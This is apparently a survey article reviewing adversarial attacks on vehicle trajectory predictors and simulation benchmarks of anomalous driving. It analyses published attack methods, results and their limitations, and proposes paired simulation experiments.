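Let $X$ be the target vehicle's recorded positions up to the last observed moment, $Y$ the positions that followed, $g$ the predictor and $E$ an error measure such as ADE. The algorithm looks for small shifts $\delta_t$ in the recorded positions that solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;E\big(g(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert\le d,\;\; v_t\le v_{\max},\;\; |a_t|\le a_{\max},\;\; |\kappa_t|\le\kappa_{\max},$$

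where $v_t$, $a_t$ and $\kappa_t$ are the speed, acceleration and curvature of the altered path at step $t$. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a curvature of 0.2 per metre means a circle with a radius of 5 metres.

| Limit | Typical value | What the search can produce without it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 1 m from the recorded position | A different manoeuvre, such as a lane change |
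| Speed | The range found in recorded traffic | A car that covers an impossible distance between two samples |
| Acceleration | Within 2 m/s² of the recorded value | A car that jerks back and forth along its lane |
| Curvature | 0.2 per metre | A car that turns on the spot |

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) sets the displacement limit at 1 metre because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has that much room on each side. Without this limit, the search could make a car that was driving straight appear to change lane. The prediction should then change too, so a large distance between it and the recorded future would not show that the predictor had made a mistake.

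The other limits keep the path drivable, because a small shift can imply violent motion. Moving one position by $\delta$ while its neighbours stay in place changes the acceleration there by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. For a shift of 10 centimetres, that is 20 m/s² at ten samples a second, which no ordinary car can achieve, but only 0.8 m/s² at two samples a second. A path that is impossible to drive can therefore look drivable in sparse data.

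Most of these studies solve the problem with projected gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how the error would change if each position moved slightly, shifts the positions in the direction that increases the error, and pulls the path back inside the limits. It often repeats these steps about a hundred times. This is a white-box attack because it needs access to the predictor's internal calculations, whereas a black-box attack uses only the predictor's outputs.

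### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) on 100 scenarios from each of three datasets: Apolloscape and nuScenes (urban traffic) and NGSIM (highway traffic). They limited speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. The attack raised ADE by an average of 167 percent and FDE by an average of 150 percent. When the attack pushed predictions in a chosen direction, 62 percent of them moved by an average of more than half a lane width.

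ADE rose by only 27 percent for GRIP++ on the highway data, but by 443 percent for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. The table gives results for all three models on Apolloscape.

| Model | ADE, recorded history | ADE, altered history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 m | 5.64 m | 2.4 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 m | 7.14 m | 3.6 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 m | 7.11 m | 5.4 |

The model that was most accurate on recorded histories lost the most accuracy on altered ones, while FQA went from least accurate to most accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it. Trajectron++ calculates features from the whole history, so a shift at any position can alter them. Giving Trajectron++ a map on nuScenes lowered its error by 22 percent on recorded histories and by 31 percent on altered ones, presumably because the attack cannot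 change the map.

Errors were also high in some scenarios without any attack. On Apolloscape, ADE was 31 percent higher when a vehicle's average acceleration exceeded 1 m/s² than in calmer scenarios. These vehicles were typically cars making ordinary manoeuvres, such as turning at an intersection or stopping at a line.

Removing half or all of the other road users from the scenes made little difference to the prediction error under attack, so the failures came mainly from how the predictors processed the target's own motion.

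Tighter limits on how far each position could move weakened the attack but did not stop it. With a 20-centimetre limit, average displacement error on Apolloscape still rose by 86 percent, compared with 239 percent under the 1-metre limit. Sustaining the error was harder because one continuous path had to cause errors in a series of predictions. The average sideways deviation was 0.95 metres over three seconds, compared with 2.49 metres for a single prediction.

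In one three-second example, a car driving beside the ego vehicle appeared to be moving into its lane. The car's path was never altered by more than half a metre, but the average leftward prediction error grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the ego vehicle's planner would respond by braking at 12 m/s², and they reproduced the attack in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

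### Making the altered path drivable

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected that limits taken from a dataset's statistics are too loose. The highest acceleration in the nuScenes data is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach, so it must come from errors in the recorded positions.

AdvDO alters the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at each step, and a vehicle model calculates the resulting positions. The method first reconstructs a denser path through the recorded points, because the nuScenes data has only two samples a second. The vehicle model is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a slight change in steering or acceleration would affect the prediction error.

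Cao and colleagues tested AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map, on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes. The table gives the results for AgentFormer with a map. The last column shows the share of altered paths that exceeded the curvature limit.

| Attack | ADE | Miss rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 28% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 2.34 m | 34% | 10% |
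| The same method with corrected limits | 1.88 m | 29% | 0% |
| AdvDO, position and motion fixed at the last observed moment | 2.23 m | 35% | 0% |
| AdvDO, position and motion fixed at the start of the history | 3.39 m | 44% | 0% |

With corrected limits, the earlier method raised ADE by only 3 percent. Much of its effect here therefore came from paths that a real car could not drive. AdvDO raised the general error measures by more than 50 percent without breaking the limit. It raised planning-aware measures, which give more weight to errors that would affect the ego vehicle's plan, by more than 37 percent.

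Cao and colleagues take the rise to 3.39 metres between the last two rows as a sign that the vehicle's current motion matters a great deal to predictors, but some of the rise may come from comparing a reasonable prediction with a future that no longer fits the altered history. The attack in the last row can also change the car's speed at the last observed moment, while the error is still measured against the recorded future. If the altered car ends its history travelling 1 m/s faster than the original, a predictor that correctly expects it to continue at that speed will be 6 metres from the recorded position after six seconds.

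To see whether the errors could cause crashes, Cao and colleagues connected the predictor to two planners, each of which updated the ego vehicle's plan every half second. Under attack, a rule-based planner collided in 12 of 150 scenes. A planner based on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the ego vehicle's path, collided in 7 and left the road in 23. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not brake or swerve in response to the ego vehicle, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

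Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, also objected that AdvDO's paths drift from the original and then do not connect to the real future. Their method first finds a sequence of positions that misleads the predictor, even if no car could follow it exactly. A simulated car then steers towards those positions with gradually changing curvature and finishes at the first point of the real future. ADE rose by 120 percent and FDE by 82 percent on average across five combinations of model and dataset. These figures are easier to interpret as prediction errors than AdvDO's largest ones, because the altered history leads into the future the predictor is meant to forecast.

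### Changing the future as well as the past

A driver who changes their approach to a junction may no longer be able to make the original turn. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who plans to turn left but drives in a way that suggests they will not. If the deception makes the turn physically impossible, a prediction that the car will not turn is correct.

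Their method, developed at Delft University of Technology, therefore alters the past and the future together as one continuous drive. It extracts the acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ from the recorded positions, changes them and then recalculates the whole drive. Over each step of length $\Delta t$, the speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ become

$$v'=v+a\,\Delta t\quad\text{and}\quad \theta'=\theta+\kappa v\,\Delta t,$$

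and the car moves $v'\Delta t$ metres in the direction $\theta'$.

The changes cannot exceed 2 m/s² in acceleration or 0.05 per metre in curvature. In attacks that aim for a large prediction error, the car's altered future path must also stay within 0.9 metres of the original route, though the car may be ahead of or behind its original position.

Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns recorded in a driving simulator. In the simulator, 16 people turned left in front of or behind an oncoming autonomous car, the ego vehicle, which always went straight at a constant speed. Trajectron++ received 1.2 seconds of history and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. The researchers timed each prediction so that the ego vehicle could only just stop before the junction.

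The next table shows the results of attacks designed to maximise ADE under different limits. All the attacks could displace the history by at most 0.9 metres.

| What the search changes | ADE | Average acceleration | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Positions, with no further limits | 4.045 m | 53 m/s² | 21 per metre |
| Positions, within limits taken from the data | 3.073 m | 49 m/s² | 20 per metre |
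| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Acceleration and curvature, with limits on the future too | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.005 per metre |

With only a displacement limit, the error was 35 times normal, but the paths required a car with a turning radius of 5 centimetres. The limits derived from the data, which follow Zhang and colleagues' method, barely helped. Schumann and colleagues suspect this is because the recordings include several collisions, whose extreme accelerations widened the limits. The high sampling rate probably contributed, because at ten samples a second even small shifts imply enormous accelerations. With all the limits in place, the error was about twice normal.

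The true worst case is higher than 0.250 metres. When the researchers set the algorithm to maximise FDE under the same limits, it found paths with an average ADE of 0.581 metres, more than twice what it found when maximising ADE itself. Gradient methods can get stuck at local optima, and this algorithm also penalises displacement before the limit is reached. A small error under attack is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is robust, since a better search might find a larger error.

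### Collisions that the prediction does not show

Altering the future also lets researchers search for collisions that the predictor misses. The usual attack leaves the car's real future unchanged, and that future is generally safe, so the worst outcome is a displacement error or a false warning. Schumann and colleagues' "false negative collision attack" searches for a drivable future in which the target hits the ego vehicle, together with a history for which the predictions stay close to the original, apparently safe ones.

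The attack succeeded in about 72 percent of cases when the search changed acceleration and curvature. The largest change to the history averaged 5 to 7 centimetres, and the predictions were about as close to the original future as they were without the attack. The predictor made its forecast 1.2 seconds before a potential collision, which would leave the ego vehicle almost no time to respond.

The other two types of attack had similar success rates, between 71 and 74 percent, but their collisions were less realistic. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Hagenus, 2024), the master's thesis behind the Delft study, shows an example in which changing positions directly moved a single future point onto the ego vehicle's path and left the others in place, producing a trajectory that no car could drive.

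The 72 percent figure partly reflects a limit on what anyone could predict. The histories hardly changed, so the collisions came mostly from what the driver did after the last observed moment. As with sudden braking, it is fairer to judge the predictor by whether it gave the dangerous future a reasonable probability. About 1.8 percent of the paths that Trajectron++ predicted under this attack led to a collision, compared with 1.5 percent for the original histories. Whether 1.8 percent is too low depends on how often drivers in that position turn into an oncoming car, which the attack does not measure.

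The result is more useful to someone designing a planner, because it shows that a forecast can look harmless when a crash is physically possible within the next second or so and the ego vehicle still has time to slow down.

### Attacks that use only the outputs

An attacker would rarely have access to the internal calculations of someone else's predictor. Zhang and colleagues found that a black-box search, which does not need this access, produced errors similar to those of their white-box attack. They also found that 90 percent of the paths computed against one model raised the error of another.

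Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, reverse the problem. They set the failure they want in advance, such as an average error of 2 metres to the left, and look for the smallest change to the history that causes it:

$$\min_{X^*}\;D(X,X^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(X^*)=1.$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the original history $X$ and the altered one $X^*$, and $c$ is 1 if the prediction fails in the chosen way and 0 otherwise. The search starts from a randomly altered history that causes the failure and moves step by step towards the original, keeping only changes after which the predictor still fails. It needs only the predictor's output for each history it tries, not gradients.

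Li and colleagues tested Trajectron++ and GRIP++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape. They counted an attack as successful if it made a car appear to be heading sideways, speeding up or slowing down, and a vehicle could drive the altered path. Success rates ranged from 41 percent, for Trajectron++ with a map, to 81 percent. Without a map, the rate for Trajectron++ on the same dataset was 78 percent. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that map information helps.

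In a separate test, changing the history by an average of 0.12 to 0.45 metres raised ADE to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. The size of this increase is weak evidence about the predictors because the researchers chose the target. On nuScenes they aimed for an ADE above 7.5 metres, and the two models without a map reached 8.15 and 8.27 metres. The success rate and the size of the change needed are better measures of how easily a predictor fails under this attack.

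### Bending the road instead

When a car swerves, the right prediction can be unclear. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a car swerves within its lane, predicting that it will enter the opposite lane could well be reasonable. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by changing the road ahead instead of the driver's past path.

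They took scenes from Argoverse and moved each map point $(s_x,s_y)$ sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead of the car it is:

$$(s_x,\,s_y)\;\rightarrow\;\big(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-b)\big).$$

The function $f$ is zero for the first $b=5$ metres of road ahead of the car. After that, it produces a single bend, two opposite bends or a series of ripples. The car must be able to take the bend, so the researchers slowed the recorded history if the car's speed exceeded $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (0.7), $g$ is gravity and $R$ is the tightest radius. For a radius of 20 metres, the highest permitted speed is about 11.7 m/s.

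A separate search for each scene and predictor looked for the bend that put the largest share of predicted points off the road. The table shows how often a prediction had at least one point off the road.

| Model | Original road | Worst altered road |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model's perfect result shows that the altered roads were drivable. Bahari and colleagues searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads and found real places where the predictors failed in the same way. The learned models seem to have relied heavily on continuing the car's past motion, which usually works because most straight stretches of road do not end in a sharp bend.

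Hallgarten and colleagues responded by using Frenet coordinates, which describe each position by its distance along a lane and its distance to the side of that lane's centre line. A car that follows a bend then appears to move in a straight line. The method finds the lanes that the target could take, runs the predictor once for each lane and converts the results back to ordinary coordinates. With LaneGCN and MultiPath++, it reduced off-road predictions on the altered roads by more than 90 percent.

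The paper's abstract says that this does not sacrifice average performance, but when each model output six paths, minFDE on the original scenes rose from 1.08 to 1.23 metres for LaneGCN and from 1.40 to 1.47 metres for MultiPath++. Allowing more paths at junctions, where there are more possible lanes, reversed some or all of the increase.

This test includes no abnormal driving, so it measures robustness to unfamiliar roads. The remedy could even make abnormal driving harder to predict, because Hallgarten and colleagues deliberately bias the model strongly towards predicting that drivers will follow their lane. That is right for a driver approaching a bend but wrong for one who is about to cut the corner or drive onto the pavement. The rule-based model would have the same problem, but worse.

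### Adversaries generated from learned traffic

Gradient attacks usually make small changes to a recorded path, whereas diffusion models can generate new behaviour. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to recorded vehicle paths. To generate traffic, it starts with noise and removes it step by step until plausible paths for all the vehicles remain.

Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained a model of this kind on nuPlan and then steered one vehicle towards dangerous behaviour. If $q(x)$ is the learned probability of a set of paths $x$, guidance aims to draw paths from

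$$p(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta\mathcal{E}(x)}.$$

The energy function $\mathcal{E}$ is low when the adversary performs the manoeuvre the researchers want. For a cut-in, it is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. For sudden braking, it rises when the adversary travels further than a chosen braking profile allows. During the later denoising steps, the algorithm shifts the adversary's path in the direction that lowers the energy. The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of this guidance, and when it is zero the model produces ordinary traffic.

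Pal and colleagues tested two planners in 25 scenes against an adversarial vehicle that cut in and braked. The adversary responds to the ego vehicle as the simulation runs, while other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The share of runs with a collision that was the ego vehicle's fault rose from 4 percent for both planners to 23 and 26 percent. The planner with the higher driving score in ordinary traffic had the lower score against the adversary. Both planners predict other vehicles' paths as part of planning, but the researchers did not report prediction errors separately, so it is unclear how many of the collisions began with a wrong prediction. They also chose the scenes by hand and concentrated on fast roads.

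A learned traffic model should keep the adversary's behaviour closer to human driving than a displacement limit does. Pal and colleagues checked this by comparing the adversary's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with those of normal traffic. But matching normal traffic closely is a questionable goal for a test of abnormal driving, which needs unlikely scenes such as cars on the wrong side of the road. Cao and colleagues criticised STRIVE, an earlier generative method, for producing such scenes, but they are a fault only if the aim is to imitate ordinary traffic.

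### From worst cases to human drivers

An adversarial trajectory proves that a predictor can fail on a particular path, which a car could drive if the limits are sound. It does not show how often a drunk, distracted or aggressive driver would take that path or one like it, so it does not establish that the predictor will also do badly with such drivers.

The worst-case error found by a search does not show how often a predictor fails. A history of four positions has eight coordinates. Suppose one predictor fails only if every coordinate falls in a particular tenth of its permitted range, and another only if every coordinate falls in a particular half. If the coordinates varied independently and evenly, the first predictor would fail once in 100 million drives and the second once in 256. A perfect search would find both failures and might give the same worst-case error for both. Real movements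 are not independent from one moment to the next, so the actual rates would differ.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their adversarial trajectories could occur naturally with reasonable probability. Their best evidence is that some normal drivers also change acceleration often. A detector based on this pattern caught 88 percent of the adversarial trajectories but also flagged 27 percent of normal ones. The overlap shows that unsteady acceleration is common, but not that normal drivers combine speed and steering in the way that causes the large errors. A more direct test would be to alter histories at random within the same limits and report the full range of errors, including the worst.

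Human drivers also have no reason to keep exploiting a predictor's weakness. An autonomous vehicle makes a new prediction several times a second, so if a driver happened to cause one bad prediction, a better one would often follow a moment later. Even a deliberate attack became much weaker when it had to last for three seconds. A better prediction helps less, however, if the bad one has already made the ego vehicle brake hard.

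Abnormal driving can also do more harm than the worst case within these limits. The braking car in the earlier example stopped 10 metres short of where constant speed would have taken it in two seconds. An attack that can change acceleration by only 2 m/s² could shift the car by at most 4 metres in that time, and a 1-metre displacement limit would allow even less. Wrong-way driving, U-turns and emergency stops are mostly outside the set of paths these attacks search. A predictor could therefore withstand every attack that slightly alters a car's path and still fail when a driver stops suddenly in a moving lane.

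## How far predictions degrade in simulated city traffic

Most adversarial attacks on trajectory predictors shift a recorded path by a metre or less. Simulated traffic can include whole manoeuvres, such as an ambulance running a red light at a junction, and the simulator records how every nearby car responds. To measure how much such a manoeuvre increases a predictor's error, researchers first need to know the error in ordinary simulated traffic.

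### Ordinary traffic at a simulated roundabout

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CARLA-Round*, simulated a single-lane roundabout in CARLA under 25 conditions, combining five types of weather with five traffic densities, from 300 to 1,500 vehicles an hour. The drivers in each condition included aggressive ones, who drove 20 percent faster than normal and followed at 1.5 metres, and cautious ones, who drove 30 percent slower and followed at 4 metres. The dataset has 449 trajectories lasting 21 seconds on average, and 68 of them form the test set.

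The researchers trained three small predictors on this traffic. An LSTM had an average error of 0.51 metres, and a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring cars, had 0.44 metres. A combination of a recurrent network and a graph network did best, with an average error of 0.35 metres and a final error of 0.62 metres. The table gives this model's average error at each density and in each type of weather.

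| Traffic density | Average error | Weather | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sparse | 0.24 m | Clear noon | 0.28 m |
| Sparse | 0.28 m | Clear sunset | 0.29 m |
| Medium | 0.33 m | Wet road | 0.31 m |
| Dense | 0.41 m | Light rain | 0.34 m |
| Very dense | 0.48 m | Hard rain | 0.42 m |

Traffic density had the largest effect on prediction error. The error doubled between the emptiest and the busiest roundabout, and grew fastest above medium density, where Zhou and colleagues say queues and sustained interactions between cars begin.

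The samples are small. The test set has fewer than three trajectories per condition, and the sparsest traffic supplied only about 8 percent of all trajectories, so the figure of 0.24 metres probably comes from five or six cars. The steady rise across all five levels still makes the effect of density fairly believable. The effect of hard rain is harder to explain. CARLA logs exact positions, so rain cannot blur the predictor's input, and the driving change the researchers specified for hard rain was a 20 percent cut in speed, which should, if anything, reduce errors in metres.

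In CARLA-Round, Zhou and colleagues labelled every driver as aggressive, normal or cautious, but they broke down the prediction errors only by weather and traffic density. The paper therefore doesn't show whether aggressive drivers were harder to predict.

They also ran the best model on rounD, the recordings of German roundabouts. Its average error there was 0.312 metres, against 0.187 for a model trained on rounD. They regard this as effective transfer, since the rounD model had 344 times as much training data. But they calculated that ratio by dividing 108,000 training samples by 314 simulated trajectories. A 21-second trajectory can supply many samples, so the real difference in data was smaller. The model evidently learned something about real roundabouts from the simulation, but a 67 percent higher error is a large increase for ordinary traffic, without any anomalous driving.

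### Emergency vehicles and yielding drivers

SIREN-Bench tests predictors on more disruptive traffic. An ambulance crossing a red light is rare in training data, and it can make nearby drivers react in unusual ways, such as stopping at the edge of a moving lane.

Zhu and colleagues ran SUMO and CARLA together and defined four emergency levels that set the rules for the emergency vehicle and all other road users.

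| Level | Siren | Emergency vehicle | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Off | Obeys the normal rules | Drive normally |
| L1 | Off | May cross red lights and stop signs and use the shoulder | Drive normally |
| L2 | On | Same privileges as in L1 | Change lane to clear its path |
| L3 | On | Same privileges, and can follow a corridor between queues | Pull over to the edge of the lane and stop until it has passed |

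CARLA's built-in traffic manager controls drivers who are behaving normally. When a driver has to yield, a separate controller takes over, with a target speed of 10 km/h for changing lane or 15 km/h for pulling over. Drivers wait when there is no room to change lane, so late reactions and half-cleared lanes can arise without being scripted. In L3, if the emergency vehicle has been almost stationary behind another car for three seconds, it plans a path through any available gap and temporarily switches off its normal collision avoidance.

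The settings for the emergency vehicle's speed and the gaps it accepts come from an earlier model that Fan Zuo, one of the SIREN-Bench researchers, calibrated with other colleagues. Zhu and colleagues added the rules for how other drivers respond.

One episode was recorded for each of seven situations, called templates. The episodes all take place in the same CARLA town and last 25 to 45 seconds each. A scored sample is one vehicle at one moment, with its history and the next five seconds of its path.

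| Template | Level | Background vehicles | Scored samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: emergency vehicle passes between two queues | L3 | 30 | 914 |
| Lane clearing: cars merge out of its lane | L2 | 20 | 1,371 |
| Red light, with traffic going the same way | L1 | 20 | 825 |
| Red light, with crossing traffic | L1 | 20 | 1,247 |
| Stop sign, with traffic going the same way | L1 | 20 | 605 |
| Stop sign, with crossing traffic | L1 | 30 | 340 |
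| Shoulder: emergency vehicle uses it while turning right | L3 | 20 | 1,760 |

### Learned predictors against constant velocity

Zhu and colleagues tested three predictors trained on NGSIM, a dataset of highway traffic recordings, and four trained on Argoverse 2, without retraining any of them. For comparison, they included the constant-velocity baseline and the Intelligent Driver Model, which Indaheng and colleagues had not done in their test of LaneGCN. The table gives errors over five seconds, averaged over the seven templates. The last column gives the average error of the best of six predicted paths, for the models that predict six.

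| Model | Trained on | ADE | FDE | minADE, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | – | 1.44 m | 3.73 m | – |
| Intelligent Driver Model | – | 1.86 m | 4.45 m | – |
| DeMo with RealMotion | Argoverse 2 | 1.88 m | 5.42 m | 0.69 m |
| DeMo | Argoverse 2 | 2.01 m | 5.99 m | 0.61 m |
| EMP-D | Argoverse 2 | 2.01 m | 5.96 m | 0.62 m |
| EMP-M | Argoverse 2 | 2.38 m | 6.87 m | 0.74 m |
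| CSP | NGSIM | 3.05 m | 6.74 m | – |
| STDAN | NGSIM | 4.59 m | 9.64 m | – |
| BAT | NGSIM | 7.08 m | 12.26 m | – |

No learned model beat the constant-velocity baseline on average. The best, DeMo with RealMotion, had an ADE 31 percent higher than the baseline's. It did slightly better than the baseline in the corridor template (1.62 metres against 1.63) and clearly better at the stop sign with crossing traffic (2.50 against 2.86).

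The poor results of the NGSIM models are not surprising, because highway recordings contain no junctions. DeMo is a more useful comparison, because it did well on recorded city traffic. On the Argoverse 2 test set, its top-ranked path ended 3.74 metres from the vehicle's true position after six seconds. In SIREN-Bench, the final error was 5.99 metres after five seconds. The comparison is rough, since Argoverse 2 scores selected targets and SIREN-Bench scores every vehicle it can, but the shorter horizon should have made the error smaller.

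The best-of-six errors are much lower, between 0.61 and 0.74 metres. Even in this unfamiliar traffic, the Argoverse models usually included a good path among their six, but they often ranked another one first. These figures are not evidence that the models beat constant velocity, which predicted only one path.

### Which encounters were hardest

The next table compares the ADE of constant velocity on each template with the average for all seven learned models and the average for the four trained on Argoverse 2. The ratios are calculated from the published errors, and a higher ratio means the learned models did worse relative to constant velocity.

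| Template | Constant velocity | All seven models | Ratio | Argoverse 2 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.63 m | 3.21 m | 2.0 | 1.68 m | 1.0 |
| Lane clearing | 1.17 m | 3.57 m | 3.1 | 1.47 m | 1.3 |
| Red light, same way | 0.96 m | 3.57 m | 3.7 | 2.43 m | 2.5 |
| Red light, crossing | 0.68 m | 2.55 m | 3.8 | 1.54 m | 2.3 |
| Stop sign, same way | 1.95 m | 3.34 m | 1.7 | 2.68 m | 1.4 |
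| Stop sign, crossing | 2.86 m | 4.82 m | 1.7 | 3.20 m | 1.1 |
| Shoulder | 0.85 m | 1.94 m | 2.3 | 1.49 m | 1.8 |

The learned models' average error was 4.82 metres at the stop sign with crossing traffic and 1.94 metres when the emergency vehicle used the shoulder. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the interaction the emergency vehicle causes rather than its own unusual motion. In their account, cars at the stop sign have to negotiate the junction while responding to a vehicle that ignores the right of way. An emergency vehicle on the shoulder drives just as unusually but disturbs other cars less.

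The level settings do not fit this explanation well. At the stop sign, the siren is off and the other drivers follow normal traffic rules, so they treat the emergency vehicle like any other car in their way. In the shoulder template, which is the easiest, they have instructions to pull over and stop. That is one of the strongest programmed responses, although Zhu and colleagues don't say how many cars pulled over in that episode.

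The constant-velocity baseline also had its largest error at the stop sign with crossing traffic, and its second largest at the other stop sign. Cars slow down, stop and pull away at stop signs even in normal driving, and a baseline that assumes constant speed gets all of this wrong. Much of the difficulty could therefore come from the stop sign itself. Relative to constant velocity, the Argoverse models did worst at the red lights, where the other drivers were again behaving normally. One possible reason is that constant velocity perfectly predicts the position of a car waiting at a red light. The models almost matched constant velocity in the corridor, where drivers were pulling over.

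The ranking of templates also depends on the measure. When the four Argoverse models are scored on the best of six paths, the stop sign with crossing traffic is the hardest template only for DeMo. By average minFDE, the hardest is the red light with traffic going the same way, at 2.5 metres, compared with 2.2 for the stop sign. Zhu and colleagues defend their conclusion by arguing that every model saw the same seven episodes, so differences between models cannot affect the ranking, but this does not rule out an effect of the measure.

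A good part of the error at the stop sign with crossing traffic may come from the emergency vehicle's own motion, an explanation that Zhu and colleagues reject. That scenario supplied 340 samples, taken at every logged frame, ten times a second. Each sample needs a full five-second history and a full five-second future, so one vehicle tracked throughout an episode of 25 to 45 seconds would supply about 150 to 350 samples. The emergency vehicle is among the vehicles scored, so it could account for nearly half of the 340 samples or more. Zhu and colleagues do not report errors separately for the emergency vehicle and the others.

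Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. Each template has only one episode, so an accident of timing or spacing could explain a difference between two templates. Consecutive samples from the same car share 4.9 of their 5 seconds of future, so the 7,062 samples contain far fewer separate examples of behaviour. The NGSIM models receive three seconds of history, while the Argoverse models receive five. None of the models was trained on simulated traffic, so part of their error may come from CARLA's driving style.

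The most important gap in SIREN-Bench is the lack of a comparison run without an emergency. Level L0 is meant to provide one with the same roads, traffic and route, but the researchers did not use it in this release. The results therefore show that these predictors do badly in this simulated traffic, but not how much worse they do because of the emergency.

### The same traffic with and without the manoeuvre

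A paired experiment would supply the missing comparison by running a scene twice from the same starting state, with the same road, vehicles, routes and random seed. The target vehicle drives normally in one run and performs the anomalous manoeuvre in the other. The same predictor makes forecasts at matching moments in both.

Let $E_{\text{real}}$ be the predictor's error on ordinary recorded traffic, $E_{\text{normal}}$ its error in the normal simulated run and $E_{\text{abnormal}}$ its error in the abnormal one. The total rise splits into two parts:

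$$E_{\text{abnormal}}-E_{\text{real}}=(E_{\text{normal}}-E_{\text{real}})+(E_{\text{abnormal}}-E_{\text{normal}}).$$

The first bracket is the error added by moving to simulation, and the second is the error added by the abnormal behaviour. Suppose the final error is 4 metres on recordings and 8 metres in the abnormal run. If the error in the normal simulated run is 5 metres, the manoeuvre accounts for 3 of the 4 extra metres. If it is 7.5 metres, the manoeuvre accounts for only half a metre, and most of the increase comes from the move to simulation. The first bracket is meaningful only if the recordings and the simulation have similar speeds and road layouts. ControlledShifts used its random split in a similar way, to show how much the error changes when the held-out scenes are not unusual.

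The experiment also needs a baseline in both runs, to show whether the learned model keeps its advantage when the driving becomes abnormal.

What the test measures also depends on when the history ends. If it ends before the two runs diverge, the predictor must give the same forecast for both, so any difference in error comes only from the futures. If it ends half a second or a second after the manoeuvre begins, the inputs differ, and the test shows how quickly the predictor responds to the manoeuvre.

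Running each SIREN-Bench template at several levels would test the explanation Zhu and colleagues prefer. The step from L0 to L1 adds an emergency vehicle that breaks the normal rules, and the step from L1 to L2 adds drivers who make way for it. If their explanation is right, the second step should raise the error more than the first, and most of that increase should come from predictions for the other vehicles. Each template would need perhaps a few dozen pairs with different seeds, and the statistics should treat each pair as one observation, however many overlapping samples it contains.

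A further check would be to retrain a copy of the predictor on ordinary simulated traffic so that it can learn CARLA's driving style. If the copy's error still rises sharply in the abnormal runs, unfamiliarity with the simulator is much less likely to be the cause.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, have already built matched runs in CARLA to test models that generate driving video. They asked what the ego vehicle's camera would have recorded if the vehicle had braked or accelerated instead. Nobody can observe both outcomes on a real road, but CARLA can rerun the same world with one action changed. In one of their cases, a car emerges from a side street in both runs, but a video model that sees only the shared history leaves that car out of its video.

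In their benchmark, the other road users repeat their movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The researchers justify this by looking only at the first second or so after the change, when other drivers would hardly have had time to react. A five-second trajectory prediction test cannot rely on that justification. Repeating the movements ensures that the two runs differ only in the manoeuvre, but cars may drive into each other in a way no real driver would. The scene is more realistic if the other vehicles react, but the difference in error then includes the effect of their reactions as well as the manoeuvre. Reporting errors separately for the target and the other vehicles would separate the two effects.

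### Simulations that include both kinds of driving

A few other studies have recorded normal and abnormal driving in the same simulator, and some come close to a paired design. Tang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *CPSOR-GCN*, had 26 people drive through four dangerous situations in a combined CARLA and SUMO simulation: a car ahead braking suddenly, a car cutting in, a cyclist crossing and an unprotected left turn. Each person drove every situation in neutral, angry and frightened states. The researchers provoked anger with congestion and dazzling headlights, and fright with a crash the participant witnessed or a collision with a cyclist.

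Each driver had a normal run to compare with the others, but Tang and colleagues report prediction errors by situation, not by emotional state. GRIP++, for example, had an average error of 2.14 metres when the car ahead braked and 0.65 metres in the left turn. They also show predictions for one driver, who swerved violently in the frightened condition and slowed sharply in the angry one. Their predictor, which takes emotional state into account, followed these movements better than a version with a simpler model of how emotion affects driving.

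The drivers reported their own emotional states, information an ego vehicle would not have about other drivers. An angry driver may also drive normally. Measuring how much anomalous driving degrades prediction would require identifying the runs in which drivers did something unusual and comparing them with the same drivers' neutral runs.

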